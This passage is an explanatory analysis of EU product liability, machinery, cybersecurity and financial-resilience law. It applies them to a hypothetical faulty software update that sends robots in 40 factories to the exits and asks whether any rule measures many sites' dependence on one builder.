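If robots in six other factories had also gathered at the exits, the builder could hardly blame one badly drawn map. A court might order the builder to disclose those incidents if the request was proportionate. The builder might object that the law reserves the Machinery Regulation's logs for national authorities. The two laws do not clearly settle this conflict, but refusing a court's order would risk a presumption of defect.

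The builder could also blame the factory for failing to mark the exits. The builder would still owe the technician the same amount, but might recover part of it from the factory afterwards.

The factory itself has no claim under the directive. According to European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the law covers damage to natural persons, meaning people and not companies. It also excludes the defective product itself and property that its owner uses only for work. Suppose the night causes these losses:

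| Loss | Amount | Can its owner claim under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| The technician's injury | €60,000 | Yes |
| Smoke damage to her private car | €15,000 | Yes |
| Pumps ruined by smoke | €120,000 | No, the factory uses them only for business |
| Damaged robots | €80,000 | No, they are the defective product |
| A week's lost production | €400,000 | No, it is a company's financial loss |

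Only €75,000 of the €675,000, or 11 per cent, is recoverable under the directive. For the rest, the factory depends on its insurance, its contract with the builder and national law. If the robots had merely stopped and hurt nobody, the directive would have given the builder no reason to prevent the stoppage, even if all 40 factories had stood still for a week. This exclusion is defensible because companies can negotiate over such losses in advance. But a builder that caps its liability in each contract may cause far more damage than it will pay for.

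The 1985 law let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The cap had to be at least 70 million ECU (the euro's predecessor), and Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new directive allows no such cap, so a company that builds thousands of identical robots could owe more if a single defect injures people at many sites.

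Unlike the Machinery Regulation, a directive needs national legislation to take effect between private parties. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for that legislation, and the new rules cover products placed on the market after that date. If a country is late, the technician cannot simply invoke the directive against the builder. The court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might have a separate claim against the state for the delay. Workers at factories in different countries could therefore have different rights after the same update, at least for a while.

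### Does any rule measure common dependence?

The rules differ in how far they look beyond the machine or site where a fault appears.

| Rule | What it addresses | Limit when many sites share a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Clear fire exits | One site | Each employer checks its own doors |
| Remote supervisory function | One machine | No maximum number of machines per supervisor |
| Risks from interacting machines | One site, if the machines form a whole | Stops at the edge of the installation |
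| Assessment by a notified body | One design, and so every site that uses it | Covers only certain safety functions |
| Software and decision records | One machine | Nobody has to combine them |
| Substantial modification | One machine or installation | Leaves out the builder's planned updates |
| ISO 10218 | One robot in part 1, one installation in part 2 | A later update may not prompt a new visit |
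| Product liability | One injured person's claim | Leaves out a company's stoppage |
| Corrective action | Every site in the EU with the product | Begins only after someone finds the fault |

The rules on corrective action come closest to treating the 40 factories as one case. If the builder has reason to believe that its robots do not meet the requirements, it must correct, withdraw or recall them. If they are dangerous, it must also immediately inform the authorities in every member state where it sold them. If an authority finds the fault first, it can demand action, and the builder must then correct all the affected products throughout the EU. The authority can also demand this when the robots meet every requirement but are still dangerous.

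To prepare for such a fault, an authority would need to know how many sites depend on the same program. Builders must be able to name the importers and distributors they supplied, but not the factories that use the machines. Under Regulation 2019/1020, a general EU law on market surveillance, authorities can ask a company how many of a product are on the market and which other models share its technical characteristics. The answers would indicate how widespread a fault was, but authorities do not have to collect them before a fault appears.

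The Commission must also consider how many people a type of machine could harm when it decides whether to require stricter assessment for that type. This criterion does not cover whether the machines would all fail at the same time.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. It covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents, and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027 they must also list the software components in new products. If a hacker had sent the robots to the exits, the other factories would probably have heard sooner, but an accidental error in a route planner may not count as a security incident.

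The same Act contains the clearest exception to the claim that no rule considers common dependence. National authorities may jointly assess how far member states across the EU depend on particular software components, and may ask manufacturers for their component lists. But the assessment is optional, and it would count components inside products. It could reveal that many robots use the same open-source library without showing that 40 factories rely on one builder's route planner. Another cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, requires larger manufacturers of machinery to consider the weaknesses of their direct suppliers. The pump factory would have to consider its robot builder's weaknesses, but not find out who else used that builder.

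EU financial law shows that measuring common dependence can be made compulsory. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their contracts for computing services and make it available to their supervisors. Before signing an important contract, banks and insurers must consider whether they would depend too heavily on one provider. EU supervisors use the registers to identify providers whose failure could disrupt many firms at once. They named the first of these providers, including Amazon Web Services, in November 2025. For factories, some rules allow authorities to study common dependence, but none requires anyone to measure how many sites a single faulty update could stop.
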